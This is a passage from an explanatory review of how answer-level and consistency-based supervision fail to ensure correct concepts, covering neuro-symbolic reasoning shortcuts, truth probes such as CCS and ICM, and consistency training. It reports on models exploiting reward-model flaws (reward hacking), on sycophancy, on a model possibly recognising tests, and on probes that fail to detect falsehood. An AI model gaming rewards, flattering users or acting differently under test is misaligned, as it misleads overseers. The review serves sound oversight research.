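It is more surprising that the labels for 4 and 9 failed, since in theory they leave only the intended mapping. The three designs seem to have failed for different reasons. DeepProbLog still misread 4 and 9 after training, so it had not learned even the labels it was given. With LTN, the researchers found that concept labels interfered with the main training objective, and they settled on a weight of only 0.01 for them. The semantic-loss model learned to read 4 and 9 correctly, but its answer layer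 is a neural network that can learn to output the right sum from wrong digits, so two correct digits no longer determine the other eight.

These results limit what an overseer can conclude from the theory. A proof that two labels are sufficient applies to a predictor that fits the labels and the answers perfectly and reasons by fixed rules. The researchers also chose their training settings first by answer quality, as is usual in the field, and this can favour settings in which the concept labels have little influence.

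A plausible explanation for the success of entropy and labels together is that the entropy term discourages the three-digit solutions, and the labels then rule out the only wrong mapping, of the 36, that keeps all ten digits distinct. That mapping exchanges even digits for odd ones, reading 0 as 5 and 4 as 9, for example. The paper does not test this explanation directly.

In another experiment, feedback on answers alone was enough to teach the intended concepts when models were trained on sums and products together. Marconato and colleagues trained three designs, DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and LTN, on the digit pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3), with their sums, their products or both. Two mappings fit the sums, the intended one and one that reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. Choosing between them at random would have been right about half of the time, but all three designs had concept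 scores of 0.0 averaged over ten runs. The share of fitting mappings that are correct was therefore a poor guide to what the networks learned. With products alone, the concept scores were 37.6 for DeepProbLog, 76.1 for the semantic loss and 78.1 for LTN. The semantic loss and LTN never read a 2 correctly, as expected, because the 2 appears only in 0 × 2, where any digit gives the right product. With both sums and products, only the intended mapping fits, and the scores rose to between 98.3 and 99.8.

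Here, outcome-based supervision solved a problem in the reasoning process because the second task depended on distinctions that the first ignored.

### What concept labels cost on real photographs

BDD-OIA is a harder test. Its training set has 16,000 dashcam frames with labels for four actions (moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right) and for 21 concepts such as "road clear". Marconato and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with and without concept labels:

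| Training signal | F1, actions | F1, concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions and entropy | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Actions, concept labels and entropy | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Concept labels raised the concept score by about 21 points and lowered the action score by about three. A developer who chose between these models by their action scores would therefore pick one with bad concepts. The model that learned from concept labels alone scored no higher on concepts than the one that learned from both signals. This suggests that about 60 is close to the highest concept score this network can reach with these labels, and that the remaining errors are mostly ordinary mistakes of perception.

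The labels are part of the problem. For many frames in which the car could turn left, the annotators had marked the concepts that permit a left turn as absent. The models learned to do the same, and their concepts for turning left collapsed even with supervision. Process-based supervision thus passes on the supervisor's errors, and these errors came from ordinary annotation of street scenes, which people understand well.

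Full supervision of this dataset takes 16,000 × 21 = 336,000 judgements. If every concept is labelled in every possible combination, this guarantees the correct mapping, whatever the rules are. Reconstruction, entropy terms and separate reading all reduce the number of wrong mappings, but whether any remain depends on the task. For this reason, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, call dense concept supervision the only trustworthy remedy. They later also credit multi-task learning with provably avoiding shortcuts in all cases. This seems right in principle, but only if someone can find enough tasks. For the car, one of those tasks would have to treat pedestrians and red lights differently, as the ambulance's rules do, and collecting the right answers for emergency driving could cost more than labelling pedestrians.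 According to the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues, finding remedies that work without expensive annotation is still an open problem.

### Using disagreement to choose labels

BEARS ("be aware of reasoning shortcuts") is designed to make a predictor uncertain about the concepts that the answers do not determine, so that users know which concepts to distrust and which to label.

Ordinary predictors are confident in their wrong concepts partly because many of them, including DeepProbLog, predict each concept independently. Suppose a network is shown a pedestrian and gives a probability of 0.5 to "red light" and 0.5 to "pedestrian". Under independence, the probability that neither is present is 0.25, so the car stops with a probability of only 0.75. Training on the correct answer, which is to stop, penalises this and favours networks that give a probability of 1 to at least one of the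 two concepts.

An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks, can avoid the penalty. For example, if one network gives probability 1 to a red light and 0 to a pedestrian, and another does the reverse, both predict "stop" with probability 1. Their average does too, but it gives each concept a probability of only 0.5. BEARS trains such an ensemble without concept labels. It trains the networks one after another and rewards each new network for correct answers and for concepts that differ from the average of the earlier ones.

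Marconato and colleagues tested BEARS on MNIST-Half, an addition task with the digits 0 to 4 in which the sums do not determine 2, 3 and 4. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. BEARS lowered concept calibration error from 0.69 to 0.37 with DeepProbLog, from 0.71 to 0.38 with the semantic loss and from 0.70 to 0.36 with LTN. Deep ensembles, a standard method that encourages diversity without taking the rules into account, lowered it only to 0.64, 0.64 and 0.69. On pairs of digits outside the training set, BEARS reduced the error from 0.87–0.88 to 0.32–0.38. The original models' confidence in their answers did not reveal the problem, because it was well calibrated on the training sums, with an error of 0.01 to 0.02.

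On BDD-OIA, the calibration error for all concepts together fell from 0.84 to 0.58. For the concepts relevant to moving forward or stopping, it fell from 0.75 to 0.14. With an overall error of 0.58, a user still cannot rely on the stated confidence.

The same uncertainty can guide labelling. In an experiment with Kandinsky patterns, which are arrangements of coloured shapes, the researchers first gave DeepProbLog concept labels for ten red squares and then let it request labels for further objects. Concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests when the objects were chosen by the uncertainty of a BEARS ensemble, but levelled off at around 75% when they were chosen at random. Choosing by DeepProbLog's own uncertainty was no better than random choice, presumably because the model assigned as much confidence to its wrong concepts as to its right ones. Answer accuracy was high throughout, so the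 researchers could not have used it to decide when to stop labelling.

An ensemble of a few networks can approximate the hard search for the most informative labels with little compute. However, the guarantee behind BEARS may require as many networks as there are fitting mappings, and the experiments used only five to ten. If all the networks get a concept wrong in the same way, the ensemble will be confident and wrong. For oversight, disagreement among the networks is therefore good evidence of a problem, but agreement is weaker evidence that there is none.

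The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues lists diffusion as another route to this kind of awareness. A diffusion-based predictor fills in the concepts over several steps, so a later concept can depend on an earlier one. For example, when shown a pedestrian, it could randomly switch on "red light" and then leave "pedestrian" off, or do the reverse. A single model can therefore represent the uncertainty that BEARS needs several models to represent. In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025), van Krieken and colleagues reported good calibration with this approach on tasks that included autonomous driving.

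### One labelled example per concept

Other recent work accepts that some labels are necessary and tries to get more out of each. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, combined neuro-symbolic training with prototypes. Their network f turns an image x into a point in space. The prototype z for a concept is the average position of its labelled examples, and the probability of the concept depends on how close the image is to each prototype:

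$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert f(x) - z_c\rVert^2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\lVert f(x) - z_{c'}\rVert^2)}$$

In an ordinary network, a concept label affects training only through the labelled image, and the training signal for all other images comes from the answer. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that with prototypes, the update for every unlabelled image also depends on its distance from the labelled examples. A label for one picture of a 4 therefore directly influences how the network treats similar pictures.

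With one labelled image per concept, the concept F1 score on MNIST-EvenOdd rose from 4% for standard DeepProbLog to 96%, and on Kand-Logic, a task with coloured shapes, it rose from 25% to 94%. Only one labelled image per digit achieved about as much as the best combination of remedies had for DeepProbLog in the 2023 experiments, although the comparison is inexact because those experiments supplied labels for only two of the ten digits.

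The method relies on images of the same concept ending up close together, which the theoretical part of the paper explicitly assumes. Handwritten digits fit this assumption well, but a single example is much less likely to be enough for a concept like "obstacle on the left", which covers parked cars, roadworks and cyclists. Still, the paper reports improvements on BDD-OIA, so the approach has some value beyond digits.

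*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) simplified the training. Its system, Soft-PNet, prepares a list of concept combinations that satisfy the rules. For each training example, it takes candidates from the list that give the right answer, weights them by how well they match the prototypes, and trains the network towards the weighted average. This avoids the need to design a new training objective for each task. Concept accuracy reached 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and 99% on the task of judging whether a 4 × 4 Sudoku board is valid. A method that searches the same kind of list without prototypes reached 27% and 32%.

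Most of that difference reflects the value of having any concept labels at all, since the weaker method had none. In the Sudoku task, for example, a network that reads every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1 can still judge every board correctly. There are 24 ways to assign the four digit names, and no number of correct answers can distinguish them. The earlier prototype method is a fairer comparison. Soft-PNet matched or exceeded it on concepts and cut the training time per pass through the data by up to half.

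### When rules carry concept information

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, instead propose changing how the rules connect to the network. They encode the rules as a matrix in which each entry refers to a specific statement, such as "the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3". When the network breaks a rule, training can correct the statement responsible. They argue that shortcuts are less likely with this approach than with methods that let a network satisfy a rule through many half-true statements.

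They tested this on MNIST-Half, first with the original four training sums (0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4) and then with more. The matrix method classified 41.1% of test digits correctly with the original four, 68.3% when they added 0 + 2, and 99.5% when they also added 0 + 3 and 0 + 4. NeurASP, which uses a logic solver during training, rose from 41.1% to 97.4% with the first extra sum. DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2% and LTN at 19.1% throughout.

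The original sums determine 0 and 1 for a network that reads each digit separately, but leave three ways to read 2, 3 and 4. Zeros and ones make up about 41% of the test images, so we would expect a score of 41.1% from a shortcut that gets the other three digits wrong. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 fixes the 2, which in turn fixes the 3 and the 4. This rules out every wrong mapping, so the matrix method's score of 68.3% at this point must be due to incomplete training.

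DeepProbLog's 0.2% cannot be due to a shortcut either, because every mapping that fits the sums reads zeros correctly, and zeros are about 19% of the images. The BEARS experiments found a concept accuracy of about 43% for DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and LTN on the same benchmark. The baselines in the 2026 comparison therefore seem to have failed to learn the task, so the matrix method's advantage is probably smaller than it looks.

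In the example that Takemura and Inoue print, the rule for the total 5 requires the two images to be a 2 and a 3. Such a rule is close to a concept label, because it names the digits behind the answer. They ran NeurASP both with the digit pairs spelled out and with ordinary arithmetic, which partly tests whether such rules help. After the first extra sum, the version with explicit pairs scored 97.4% and the other 41.1%. On the original four sums, however, both scored about 41%, so explicit pairs cannot be the whole explanation.

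Another of their experiments shows how a model can satisfy a rule without learning anything from it. They removed all labels for the digit 6 and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees. A network can comply by never classifying a rotated image as a 9. The network trained with the semantic loss did this, classifying no rotated sixes as 9 and recognising no sixes. An overseer who measured only how often each model obeyed the rule would have given it a perfect score. DeepProbLog and NeurASP recognised no sixes either. The matrix method recognised 92.3% of them, and DeepStochLog, a method based on probabilistic grammars, recognised 97.7%. On a second collection of handwritten digits, these figures dropped to 42.4% and 56.6%.

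### Step labels for language models

Language-model researchers have studied the same choice between feedback on answers and feedback on steps, mostly in mathematics. Uesato and colleagues compared the two on grade-school arithmetic, and a year later *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used reward models to choose the best of many attempts at each problem. A process reward model, trained on human labels for each step, selected a correct solution for about 78% of competition problems, compared with about 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers.

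That study also found that step labels were about 2.6 times as efficient when human labellers were given solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. In the Kandinsky experiment, too, well-chosen labels were worth several random ones. However, selecting solutions with wrong answers would not help against a reasoning shortcut, because a shortcut produces no wrong answers on the training tasks. An overseer would need another signal for choosing what to label, such as disagreement within a BEARS ensemble.

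Because human step labels are expensive, developers have looked for automatic substitutes. A common one, Monte Carlo estimation, has a language model continue a solution from a given step many times and rates the step by how often the continuations reach the correct answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on these ratings were worse at identifying faulty steps than those trained on judgements by humans or by another language model. They also found that the usual test of process reward models, checking whether the solutions they select have correct answers, gives higher scores to models that accept bad reasoning behind a right answer.

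In the extreme case of the car, applying the rules to the false step "there is a red light" always gives "stop", which is the correct answer for a pedestrian. Monte Carlo estimation would give this step a perfect rating. More generally, any step label derived from final answers will mark a reasoning shortcut as correct. This is an inference from the definitions, and it would be easy to test on a benchmark with recorded concepts.

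The *DeepSeek-R1* report (2025) describes process reward models as an unsuccessful attempt. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check automatically, and a model in training could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Neuro-symbolic benchmarks avoid the first two difficulties because their designers choose the concepts in advance and record their true values. This makes experiments cleaner, but it also means that the benchmarks cannot show how to divide open-ended reasoning into checkable steps.

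In both lines of research, correct answers are poor evidence of correct steps, but the size of the problem differs enormously. In the experiments by Uesato and colleagues, even the model that learned from answers alone had faulty steps in only about a fifth of its correct solutions. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the semantic-loss model had an F1 score of 99.3 for its answers and 0.2 for its concepts. MNIST-EvenOdd uses digit pairs chosen to make wrong concepts compatible with the right sums, so its figures are weak evidence of how common such errors are elsewhere.

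Step labels and concept labels also measure different things. A person who labels steps in a mathematical solution mostly judges whether one line follows from earlier lines. The facts of the problem are also in the text, so the labeller can notice if the model has misread them. Someone who labels concepts has to compare a claim with something outside the reasoning.

Success at labelling mathematical steps is therefore weak evidence that step labels would catch a misgrounded concept. The difference matters when a language model reasons about material the labeller does not have, such as a photograph, a long document or the output of another program. A labeller who sees only the written reasoning is then in the same position as the overseer without the photograph.

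## Experiments with consistency checks in place of labels

An overseer who has neither the answers nor the photographs can still check whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. If the car's model detects a pedestrian in the road and then, a tenth of a second later, an empty road, one of the two outputs is probably wrong, even if the overseer cannot tell which. Label-free methods use checks like this as a training signal. Whether the model learns the right concepts depends on how many wrong ones pass the same checks.

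### Rules without answers

The semantic loss, which appeared above as one way of training on rules, still makes sense after someone removes the labels. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, defined it for a rule K and a network that gives each yes-or-no concept i a probability p_i. Up to a constant factor, it is

$$L(K, p) = -\log \sum_{c \,\models\, K} \;\prod_{i:\, c_i = 1} p_i \prod_{i:\, c_i = 0} (1 - p_i)$$

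The sum runs over every combination c of concept values that satisfies K. The loss is therefore the negative logarithm of the probability that independently drawn concepts satisfy K. Suppose K requires exactly one lamp of a traffic light to be on, and the network gives the red, amber and green lamps probabilities of being on of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The probability of satisfying K is then 0.582, and the loss is 0.54.

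When a training example has a task label, the label becomes part of the rule. For a photograph labelled "stop", the sum includes only combinations with a red light or a pedestrian. In the earlier dashcam example, these had a total probability of 0.92, so the loss is −log 0.92, or about 0.08.

Without the label, if fixed rules compute the answer from the concepts, they may provide no training signal, because any set of concepts produces an answer that agrees with it. Rules provide a signal only if they restrict the concepts themselves, as with the traffic light, or relate several inputs to each other, and even then the signal can be weak. Xu and colleagues show that any definite combination of values that satisfies the rule has a loss of zero. A network that classifies every traffic light as green therefore has zero loss, as does one that always confuses red with green.

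Xu and colleagues intended the semantic loss to supplement labels, not replace them. They trained a network on 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, ten for each digit, and used the remaining training images without labels. The only rule was that each image shows exactly one digit. Accuracy was 78.5% without the semantic loss and 98.4% with it, close to the 99.4% the network reached with all the labels. On pictures of clothing, also with 100 labels, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 86.7%. The rule pushes the network to assign each unlabelled image confidently to one class, which helps it place the boundaries between classes. But the rule doesn't specify which class is which, so the network had to learn that from the 100 labels.

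### A relation that an empty solution satisfies

Relations between images carry more information than a rule about each image separately, but they can have useless solutions too. Suppose we collect triples of digit images in which the third digit is the sum of the other two, such as 1, 2 and 3, and train a network on this relation alone. A network that classifies every image as 0 satisfies the relation, because 0 + 0 = 0.

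The other solutions are easy to list for a network that reads each image separately. As before, a(2) is the network's reading of a 2. The triple 0 + 0 = 0 requires a(0) to be 0. Similarly, 1 + 1 = 2 requires a(2) to be twice a(1), 1 + 2 = 3 requires a(3) to be three times a(1), and so on. If the triples cover all ten digits, a(9) is nine times a(1) and has to be a single digit, so a(1) can only be 0 or 1. That leaves two mappings, the intended one and one that reads everything as 0. If the images only go up to 4, a(1) can also be 2, in which case the network doubles every digit.

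The next table shows how many mappings fit for each of several relations, assuming the data include every example of the relation within the given range. The network may answer with any digit from 0 to 9.

| Relation required of the readings | Images of 0 to 4 | Images of 0 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| The third digit is the sum of the other two | 3 | 2 |
| The same, plus triples in which the third is the product | 2 | 2 |
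| Sums, and at least two digits get different readings | 2 | 1 |
| The second digit is one more than the first | 6 | 1 |

Checking products rules out the doubling solution but not the all-zero one, since 0 × 0 = 0. A ban on giving every digit the same reading rules out the all-zero solution but not the doubling one. Checking the relation "one more than" also rules out giving every digit the same reading, and with all ten digits it leaves only the intended mapping.

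In principle, then, a rich enough set of relations can determine every concept without labels. But whoever collected the triples had to know which digits add up, and could have used that knowledge to label the images. Photographs of a mechanical counter, taken one tick apart, would supply the relation "one more than" without anyone reading a digit. If the counter rolls over from 9 to 0, however, the relation forms a cycle and ten mappings fit, one for each possible starting point.

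These counts are derived from the relations and describe only which solutions the relations permit. In practice, training might well favour the all-zero solution, because a network can produce it without learning anything about the images.

### Statements and their negations

Anyone can negate a statement without knowing whether it is true, and exactly one of the two versions should be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used this relation in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to build Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), an influential early method meant to find what a language model represents as true, even when its output is false.

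CCS takes a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and appends "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another. The language model processes both texts, and CCS records its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally. It then trains a probe, a small classifier that turns the activations for each text into a probability that the text is true. Writing p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, the loss for one question is

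$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, this term has a useless solution, giving every text a probability of 0.5. The second term prevents this by requiring one of the two probabilities to be close to 0.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS with six language models on ten datasets. Its average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and adjusting their answers so that half were "yes". These averages leave out one model, which had trained on most of the datasets. A probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. This was good evidence that a model's activations can contain correct information that its output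 does not reflect.

However, the loss explains little of this success. For each question, it is zero if the probe gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No", or the reverse. If n questions are logically unrelated, either option is available for each, so there are 2ⁿ confident and consistent labellings. Most datasets in the study supplied 600 training questions, which gives about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ such labellings, of which one is correct.

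A linear probe like the one Burns and colleagues used may be unable to produce some of these labellings. They also subtracted the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts. The probe's average score, before conversion to a probability, is then the same for both groups, so the probe cannot answer "yes" to every question or "no" to every question. This excludes the counterpart of the all-zero solution, but it also excludes the correct labelling if every answer in the dataset happens to be "yes".

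The loss also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, which requires some labels, but they suggested that conjunctions could identify the right one without any. "A and B" is true only if both parts are, so a probe that has true and false reversed will sometimes rate "A and B" as true and A as false, which is inconsistent.

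Adding more logical constraints of this type would still not identify the correct labelling. Any assignment of true and false to n unrelated statements determines the values of all their negations and conjunctions, so each of the 2ⁿ possible assignments describes a coherent possible world.

### The same symmetry in two literatures

Reasoning shortcuts have a similar origin. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues trace them to symmetries in the rules, such as the one between red lights and pedestrians. In CCS, "exactly one of these two statements is true" still holds if their truth values are swapped. The two-bit XOR task has the same symmetry.

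This comparison is an inference from the mathematics, and the two cases differ in how the number of solutions changes with more data. A digit network that treats all images of a 4 alike has a fixed number of possible mappings, and more data can only reduce the number that fit. With CCS, each additional unrelated question doubles the number of consistent labellings. The digit tasks therefore correspond better to a probe that must apply one simple criterion to all questions. The practical issue for such a probe is how many simple criteria there are besides truth.

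### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can achieve zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they have an even number of words. The probe gives the "Yes" text a probability of 1 when the question has the property and 0 when it does not, and does the opposite for the "No" text. A second theorem shows that flipping any existing probe's answers on an arbitrary set of questions leaves a corrected, symmetric version of the loss unchanged.

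The theorems do not imply that a real probe would learn such a property, or that a linear probe could represent it, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what probes learn, using three language models of up to 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and the researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many of the CCS probes instead separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts with 100% accuracy. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

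In a more realistic version, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A third experiment asked for the topic of a text and never stated Alice's opinion on it. The prompt contained examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies. CCS still performed well on other topics, so an overseer who spot-checked only those would have seen nothing unusual.

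When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the activations, they still saw groups for the reviews' sentiment as well as for the inserted word, but the groups for the inserted word were further apart. They concluded that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent. In support of this, CCS mostly agreed with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most, without checking consistency.

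They caution that the Alice probe might track her opinion or might only detect whether the word "positive" in the prompt matches the word at the end. They also expect the problem to persist in better methods, because a capable language model can probably represent what many different people believe, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. This last step is speculation, but it is hard to see which consistency check could separate such beliefs from the truth.

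### Labels that a model can predict from one another

If many labellings are consistent, something else has to select among them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* uses the language model's own expectations for this. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels D that maximises

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

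The sum measures mutual predictability. For each example x_i, the language model estimates the probability of the label y_i given all the other examples and their labels. The term I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labeled "true", and α sets the balance between the two terms.

The paper illustrates this with two pairs of opposite claims. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether hacking unit tests or writing correct code is more harmless. Consistency requires exactly one "true" in each pair, which leaves four labellings. A pretrained model has learned from its training text that honesty and correct code are both on the harmless side. If the claim favouring one is labelled "true", the model assigns a high probability to the same label for the claim favouring the other, so the intended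 labelling gets a high score.

Checking every labelling would take far too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one label at a time, resolving contradictions as they arise. It keeps changes that raise the score and, to avoid getting stuck, sometimes keeps one that lowers it. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels. The next table gives the resulting accuracy on three tasks for Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters.

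| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on labels from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge solutions to school mathematics problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judge answers to questions that invite misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choose the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's judgement per example) |

ICM has an advantage in the comparison with CCS because it changes the whole model, while CCS only trains a probe. The comparison with outside labels is more impressive. In the mathematics task, a solution counted as correct only if both its steps and its final answer were right, so the result is also relevant to process-based supervision.

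Compared with people, ICM did even better at guessing from a blog post whether a man or a woman wrote it, a task people find hard. It reached about 80%, the same as training on correct labels, while human annotators reached 60%. The researchers also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. Another reward model assigned these scores, so they depend on that model's judgement.

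The paper attributes most of the method's success to mutual predictability rather than to the logical checks. Removing the checks lowered accuracy only moderately on the misconceptions task. On the task of choosing replies, however, the search without the checks almost always gave every example the same label, which is the all-zero solution again.

This success depends on what the model already knows. To show this limit, the researchers invented a person who prefers poems that mention the sun. They generated pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun" and asked which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Labels based on the word would have been perfectly consistent, and a model that saw enough of them could probably have predicted the rest. But nothing in the task pointed to the sun, and the model does not normally judge poems by whether they mention it. The researchers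 designed the task to be impossible without outside information, so the failure is not a defect of the search. The result shows that ICM can only recover a concept that is already salient, meaning one that the model readily applies to the data without instruction.

### Truth competing with other features

On standard benchmarks, truth or correctness may be the most salient concept. Canavan and colleagues built datasets in which it was not, and tested CCS, principal component analysis and several ways of prompting on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Instead of ICM, they tested a related method that needs less computation and repeatedly labels examples using the model's own earlier labels. They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains a probe on correct labels for a simple task, here comparing two numbers, and applies it to the hard task.

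In one test, the researchers took pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems and added a remark that a professor agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the distraction was unusual punctuation, and within 2 points when it was a change of grammatical tense. The loss thus seems to depend on how salient the distraction is, though the researchers inferred salience from these results and did not measure it separately.

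Another dataset consisted of political statements with two sets of labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. Every method's predictions matched political leaning better than correctness when the prompt asked for leaning, and nearly all of them still did when the prompt asked for correctness. An overseer who used such a method to find false claims would in effect be sorting statements by political leaning.

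Imbalanced training data had mixed effects. CCS did clearly worse when all the mathematics solutions in the training set were correct, as expected from the way it subtracts averages. When they were all incorrect, it did about as well as on balanced data or better, which surprised the researchers. Results were worse on a security task, in which the methods had to tell harmless sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after training on data where 99% or 100% of the sequences were harmless. Canavan and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). No method trained on these data exceeded 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which does not use them, reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

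The security data also contain an accidental clue, which Canavan and colleagues disclose in an appendix. A weaker language model wrote at least one of the commands in 58% of the harmless sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could score above chance by recognising that model's style. This shows how easily a rival feature can get into a dataset of natural or generated text, even when its builders are looking for one.

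The last test mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics. The researchers measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics. This share is 50% if a method scores both kinds of claim the same way, and no label-free or easy-to-hard method reached 60%. As the researchers acknowledge, this mixture is not very realistic, and some methods mainly learned to tell the two sources apart.

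They tried two remedies. The first was to train a probe on the CCS loss and labels from the easy task together, hoping the labels would exclude irrelevant features. The second was to combine up to 256 probes or principal components, hoping at least one had found the right feature. Some combinations did better. On the political statements, for instance, ensembles of principal components were the only methods whose predictions did not track political leaning more closely than correctness. But neither remedy worked reliably across the tests.

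Labels helped less here than in Xu and colleagues' experiments, where 100 labels made the semantic loss very effective. Those labels came from the same task and named the classes the network had to learn. Labels for comparing numbers indicate the intended concept only if the model uses the same notion of truth for numbers as for political claims, and whether it does is part of what an overseer would want to find out.

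### The case for consistency training

Consistency can still be a useful training signal, and Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make a strong argument for it in *Position*. Most training judges each response separately, but some failures appear only when one compares responses. A sycophantic model adapts its answers to the user's opinion, so it may give equally plausible but conflicting replies to two users who disagree. Checking that the answer stays the same would expose this without an answer key. Pres and colleagues argue that such checks are also easier to write than correct responses, because judging whether two answers agree is usually simpler than producing a good one.

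They don't propose to train on consistency alone. One version of their objective is to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\right]$$

where φ is 0 if the responses y₁ and y₂ to two related inputs are consistent and −1 if they are not. The term 𝓛 rewards good individual responses or keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, and λ sets the weight of consistency. Pres and colleagues include 𝓛 because they recognise that consistency has trivial solutions, such as a model so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict.

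This division of labour is sound and resembles how Xu and colleagues combined a rule with a few labels. A first term based on correct answers can exclude some of the solutions that are consistent but wrong. But if the first term only keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, training will tend towards the consistent behaviour nearest to what the model already does, which may be bad.

Some evidence supports this concern. In experiments with planted misbehaviour, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* found that label-free consistency training suppressed some brittle faults, including reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how developers score it, but amplified more coherent faults, especially sycophancy. According to the paper, the outcome depends on which behaviours remain stable under the variations used in training. This may explain why consistency training seems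 able both to cure sycophancy and to worsen it. Training penalises a model for following the user's opinion if the training set varies that opinion, but not if it only rephrases the question. The paper recommends reducing sycophancy by other means before consistency training and searching for faults again afterwards.

Pres and colleagues also discuss the worry that strong pressure for consistency could lead a model to develop a stable picture of itself, which might help it recognise when someone is testing it. They reply that a model that describes its own behaviour consistently should be easier to audit, but they concede that consistency between behaviour and explanation does not guarantee honesty.

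### What a digit task can and cannot imitate

Farquhar and colleagues inserted the word "Banana" themselves, so they could show that probes had learned it. Canavan and colleagues had a dataset with labels for political leaning, so they could show that methods followed it. When a probe matches neither the truth nor any feature the researchers thought of, they can only say that it failed. Natural text has too many possible features to list.

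In a small task, an experimenter can list every solution that passes the consistency checks. For triples of digits from 0 to 4, the relation "the third is the sum" has exactly three solutions: the intended one, the doubled one and the all-zero one. An experimenter could train many networks on the relation, count how often each solution appears, and then test whether an extra check or a single concept label changes the proportions. They could also work out in advance which check would remove which solution. This would cleanly test whether a label-free method fails because its checks allow too many solutions or because training does not find the best one, two causes that are hard to separate in experiments on language models.

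Such an experiment would be much less informative about which solution a large model would reach. Small networks do favour some solutions over others. In the experiments by Marconato and colleagues, all three designs ended up with the wrong digits when two mappings fitted the sums of three digit pairs. But this bias comes from the architecture and the training procedure. When ICM works, it does so because a pretrained model already associates the word "true" with a concept and applies that concept to new examples. The professor's remark disrupts label-free methods because the model has also learned to take account of what experts think. A digit network starts from random values and has no such associations, so before training its output labelled "3" is no more related to threes than its output labelled "5".

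## Measurements on pretrained language and vision models

The small networks in the earlier experiments lack a pretrained model's associations and reason by hand-written rules, whereas a language model has learned its own ways of drawing conclusions. Learned rules make wrong concepts more likely, but the effect of pretraining is harder to judge.

### When the model learns the rules as well

Like a neuro-symbolic predictor, a concept bottleneck model turns an input into concepts. But it learns from data how to get from the concepts to the answer, usually with a simple layer that people can inspect. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory of reasoning shortcuts to these models.

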